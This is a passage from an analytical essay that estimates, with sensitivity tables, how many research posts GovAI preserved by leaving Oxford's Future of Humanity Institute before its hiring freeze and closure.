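- Outside Oxford, GovAI had 20 staff by then, close to GovAI's own figure for the start of that year.

About six posts would have remained (10 × 0.8^2.3). With a survival share between 0.4 and 0.8, the closure would have eliminated between one and four of them. The freeze would have prevented 14 posts, for a net loss of about 11 if other organisations had replaced a fifth of them, or about three if they had replaced four-fifths.

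### Correcting the starting number

Oxford did not employ all ten people. GovAI's annual report for 2020 lists Robert Trager, Joslyn Barnhart and Eoghan Stafford as visitors and Anton Korinek as an outside affiliate, so these academics could not have lost their jobs because of a freeze at Oxford. Allan Dafoe was leaving for DeepMind.

That leaves Ben Garfinkel, Markus Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and Anne le Roux. Toby Shevlane joined from FHI soon after the relaunch, and Noemi Dreksler's position in 2021 is unclear. The starting number is therefore between four and six. If it was five, about three would have remained by early 2024. The freeze would have prevented 17 posts, and the closure would have eliminated between 0.6 and 1.8.

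The table compares the two starting numbers. Each range runs from a survival share of 0.8 to one of 0.4.

| Replacement share *r* | Posts preserved, starting from ten people | Posts preserved, starting from five people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.4 to 14.8 | 14.2 to 15.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 to 10.6 | 9.1 to 10.3 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 to 6.4 | 4.0 to 5.2 |

The correction hardly changes the total, because a smaller starting team means fewer people lost in the closure but a larger gap between that team and the 20 staff GovAI actually had.

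### Checking the other inputs

An annual attrition rate of 20% looks reasonable. Four of the ten people from the relaunch were still on the team five years later, a loss of about 17% a year. FHI might have lost people faster. Sandberg's guess that it extended about 30% of first contracts implies a yearly loss of 23% if every contract lasted three years, or 35% if they all lasted two. But those rates come from a time when FHI could choose whom to keep, and during a freeze it would have tried to keep almost everyone.

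The assumption of no hiring may be too strict. In the same annual report for 2020, GovAI planned to hire researchers in 2021 and run its fellowship again, so its leaders apparently expected either exceptions or an early end to the freeze. FHI did win a few exceptions. If such exceptions had let GovAI keep two more people until 2024, the estimate would fall only from 9.7 posts to 9.5, with both shares near the middle of their ranges (*r* = 0.5, *s* = 0.6).

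The figure of 20 staff includes people in visiting posts. Between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2024, GovAI hosted 13 research scholars, who stay for a year. Its core team had nine researchers in 2020, and its research team had 11 at the start of 2025, according to its latest annual report. GovAI therefore seems to have grown mostly by adding scholars and support staff, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of people.

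Some of the support staff also did work that FHI or the faculty would otherwise have done, so their posts replaced existing capacity and should not count as a gain. If three of the 20 posts were like this, which is a guess, the estimate falls from about ten posts to about eight.

### How much others would have replaced

The replacement share is the hardest number to estimate. GovAI's donors also supported similar groups, so money that GovAI didn't receive could have gone to them. Some of these groups were growing quickly. AI Impacts, the research group behind the later surveys of AI experts, went from two full-time staff to seven in 2022 (Stewart and Grace, 2022). The think tank Rethink Priorities, which also works on subjects such as animal welfare, expected to hire 32 people that year and finish it with 58 permanent staff (Rethink Priorities, 2022). If it could hire that many, it could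 presumably have hired several more.

But AI Impacts had more than 250 applicants for about five jobs, and GovAI accepted only around 5% of applicants to its 2020 fellowship. Someone GovAI could not hire might therefore have found a job elsewhere only by taking it from another candidate. The number of people working in the field would have stayed the same unless another organisation had created an extra post, which takes a manager as well as money. Garfinkel and Anderljung could supervise new researchers, but if GovAI had stayed, both would have been in an institute that could not recruit any.

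If GovAI had stayed at Oxford, not all of its funding would have moved elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, its main funder, kept supporting FHI during the freeze, so GovAI might have received money that it could not spend and that would have funded no research while it remained in a university account.

A replacement share of about half seems a fair guess for 2021 to 2024. It was probably lower at the start of that period, when there were fewer similar organisations, and higher by the end. If funders would soon have found equally good uses for the money, a share of 0.8 would be more suitable, which reduces the benefit of leaving to about five posts.

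### Whether GovAI would have left later anyway

GovAI had considered setting up a nonprofit before Dafoe's job offer, and most of its members worked outside Oxford, so it might have left after another year or two of the freeze. If so, comparing it with a GovAI that stayed until FHI closed would overstate the benefit of leaving in 2021.

Suppose GovAI had left in October 2022. After a year of the freeze, four of its five Oxford employees would have remained. If it had then added staff at its average rate after the real departure, about 6.5 a year, it would have had between 12 and 13 people by early 2024. In that case, leaving in 2021 would have gained seven or eight posts, or just under four after replacement, and the closure would not have mattered. Giving this scenario an even chance makes the overall estimate about seven posts.

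The best reason to doubt that a later departure was likely is that FHI's senior staff discussed moving for years and never did. Without the DeepMind offer, GovAI would have had no deadline either, and each resignation would have left fewer people to organise a move. But GovAI had better prospects outside the university than FHI's philosophers did, and cared less about its university status.

A later departure might also have been harder to arrange. The charity that sponsored GovAI faced an official inquiry from December 2022, after the collapse of FTX, and a year later decided not to take on new projects. If GovAI had waited until 2023, it would probably have needed another sponsor or its own legal entity.

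### Whether the staff would have regrouped after the closure

If GovAI had still been part of FHI when it closed in April 2024, GovAI's remaining staff could have started again together. They knew their funders, and governments wanted their advice. FHI's digital minds researchers partly re-formed as a new nonprofit, even though there was far less demand for their subject.

Regrouping would have raised the survival share, perhaps almost to 1. But even a full recovery by three people would save only three posts, and it would not make up for the researchers GovAI never hired or the work they would have done. The survival share therefore matters little here, though it is very important when deciding whether to leave a host that might close.

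The possibility of regrouping limits how long the benefit lasted. A team of three that began hiring in April 2024 could have reached 20 people by the end of 2026 at GovAI's earlier rate, or by the end of 2025 at the ten posts a year that GovAI added in 2024 and 2025. GovAI had 20 people at the start of 2024, so leaving in 2021 may have put it two or three years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The size of its team in 2026, 60 people, is therefore a poor measure of what the departure saved.

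### Growth in the whole field

Other organisations in AI governance also grew, including some that never had to leave a host institute. One is the Institute for Law & AI, which studies how law should deal with AI. Its annual report for 2025 records growth from 20 to 28 staff that year, or 40%, while GovAI grew from 30 to 40, or 33%. The institute's summer fellowships attracted 6,089 applications in 2025, up from 638 the year before. GovAI had a similar jump in applications a year earlier.

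These numbers make it hard to attribute GovAI's recent growth to independence. They are weaker evidence about the years of the freeze, when the field was smaller. For illustration, a group of five that grew by 40% a year would have had about 11 people after 2.3 years, so general growth would account for about six of the 15 posts GovAI added by early 2024. The rest may reflect GovAI's reputation and fundraising, or just that very small groups can grow faster in percentage terms, as AI Impacts did.

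Even so, a group can benefit from a growing field only if it can hire. FHI worked on the same subjects and had plenty of money, yet it shrank. Donors and applicants were available to GovAI because the field grew, but the freeze would have stopped GovAI from using them. GovAI needed both a growing field and the freedom to hire, so the field's growth does not reduce the 17 posts that the freeze would have prevented.

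Field growth matters more for the replacement share, because expanding organisations could more easily have used GovAI's money and recruits. By 2025, some of GovAI's influence also had close substitutes. Anderljung was a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI, gave legal advice on the same code. If GovAI had not existed, the European Commission would have found other experts.

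However, the institute is not a fully independent comparison, because GovAI lists it among the organisations its 2025 fellows went on to join. If GovAI's training helped other organisations grow, some of the field's growth would have been lost had GovAI closed.

### What the departure did to FHI

The departure that helped GovAI may also have weakened FHI, which lost its largest team in the first year of the freeze and could not replace it. If that loss hastened the closure, the estimate should include the harm to the people who stayed.

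GovAI probably gave FHI some protection within Oxford. In 2020 it reported increasingly productive connections with the university's politics and computer science departments and its new Ethics in AI Institute. GovAI could therefore have supplied some of the go-betweens that Sandberg thinks FHI lacked.

GovAI also did much of FHI's more conventional academic work. Its 15 academic publications in 2020 included articles in the established political science journals *International Organization* and *Security Studies*. The faculty reportedly valued such papers, although philosophers may have given little credit for work outside their subject. After GovAI left, FHI had less of this work to point to.

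There is no direct evidence that any of this changed the faculty's decision. The freeze began before GovAI left and continued afterwards. If the university closed FHI because it could not manage the institute, as Bostrom says he was told, GovAI's departure should have helped. Sandberg's list of FHI's failures covers university politics, communication and internal organisation, but not the loss of GovAI. He might have been reluctant to blame former colleagues, so the omission is only weak evidence that the loss did not contribute to the closure.

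The two groups also stayed in contact. They shared Trajan House, whose designers wanted people from its different organisations to mix in the lunch room. In 2022, while Toby Ord was still at FHI, GovAI published his study of the development of the atomic bomb.

By a rough calculation, GovAI's departure would have had to bring FHI's closure forward by about 20 months to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely, though a smaller effect is quite possible. If GovAI grew steadily from five people to 20, its staff did about 29 years of work between the relaunch and early 2024. If it had stayed and shrunk from five people to three, they would have done about nine. The difference is 20 years of work, or ten after allowing for replacement. If FHI had 15 people left and 60% of their work continued after the closure, closing a year earlier would have lost six years of work, so losing ten would take about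 20 months. The number of people left at FHI is invented, and GovAI probably did most of its hiring late in the period, which would make the gain smaller.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The central case gives 9.7 posts, with five people at the start, 20% attrition, no later departure, a replacement share of 0.5 and a survival share of 0.6.

| Assumption | Values tried | Posts preserved |
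|---|---|---|
| Replacement share | 0.8 to 0.2 | 4.6 to 14.8 |
| Chance that GovAI would have left a year later | 100% to 0% | 3.8 to 9.7 |
| Posts doing work that Oxford would have provided | 3 to 0 | 8.2 to 9.7 |
| Survival share | 0.8 to 0.4 | 9.1 to 10.3 |
| People on Oxford's payroll at the start | 6 to 4 | 9.6 to 9.8 |
| Yearly attrition | 10% to 35% | 9.6 to 9.8 |

The estimate is most sensitive to the replacement share, which changes it by about ten posts. Two people who agree about everything that happened at Oxford could still reach estimates of how much GovAI saved that differ by a factor of three, because they disagree about what funders and job applicants would have done otherwise. More evidence about FHI would not settle this. Knowing what GovAI's funders would otherwise have done with its grants, and where the people it hired from 2021 to 2023 had their next-best offers, would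 help more.

Attrition and the starting number hardly matter in the central case. Each extra person who stays reduces the loss from the freeze by 0.5 posts and increases the loss from the closure by 0.4, so the two changes almost cancel out.

### What headcount leaves out

A count of posts gives a new research assistant the same weight as an experienced director. It also leaves out some of what GovAI built up as an organisation, though some of that would have survived without the departure. Dafoe, Trager and Barnhart, for example, wrote a paper on women's suffrage and war while working at three different universities, with a fourth co-author elsewhere. Established academics can keep up that kind of working relationship without a shared employer, but junior researchers who have just met in a seminar usually can't.

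The fellowship was more at risk. GovAI had seven fellows in 2020, then trained 36 in 2022 and 2023, who together did nine years of full-time work. The estimate leaves fellows out because they were not staff. Oxford might have let a small version continue, since short visits don't always need an employment contract, but FHI did not open its own summer fellowship in 2021. The research scholars' later careers suggest how much such programmes can add. One member of the first cohort now leads a team at the think tank Demos, and another founded an organisation that arranges talks between American and Chinese researchers, according to GovAI's report on 2023. People this able might well have reached similar jobs anyway, though probably somewhat later.

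Leaving also affected GovAI's reputation. When Bostrom's old email became public in January 2023, GovAI was no longer part of the institute he directed. If it had stayed in FHI, it would have had to deal with that controversy just as governments were becoming interested in its work. But independence had also caused embarrassment, because GovAI's sponsor had financial links to FTX, so the gain in reputation was probably small.

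The timing of GovAI's growth matters more. In 2023 Britain held the first global summit on AI safety, the United States issued a long executive order on AI, and the European Union negotiated the final text of its AI Act. Officials wanted advice and had few people to ask. An expert available that year could influence rules that would be much harder to change later. If GovAI had stayed at Oxford, it would have been near its smallest size that year, and even a quick recovery after April 2024 would have come too late.

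Some of GovAI's work in 2023 would probably have happened without the departure. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which argued for regulating the most capable AI models, had 24 authors from many organisations. Its first three authors, Anderljung, Barnhart and Korinek, had all been on the team at the relaunch, and only Anderljung had worked for Oxford. They could have written it together if he had remained at FHI. Experts cited the paper in testimony to both houses of Congress, which made it some of GovAI's most visible work, and it depended little on the freedom to hire.

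Other projects depended much more on new people. GovAI surveyed experts on 50 practices that companies building very advanced AI might adopt and found broad agreement on many of them. Four of the survey's seven authors had not been on the 2021 team. Elizabeth Seger, a research scholar at GovAI, was the first author of a report on the risks of letting anyone download powerful AI models. GovAI says the report attracted policymakers' attention in the United States, Britain and the EU. GovAI also lent staff to the British government as it prepared for the summit, which a team of three could hardly have done.

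GovAI is the main source for these claims about its influence, and it has an obvious interest in them. Without GovAI, other researchers might have given some of the same advice, just as some of the posts might have been replaced. But that would have taken time, and in 2023 governments were making decisions within months. If GovAI's advice was good, a post there that year was probably worth more than one in 2021 or 2025, and the estimate of ten posts understates what leaving preserved.
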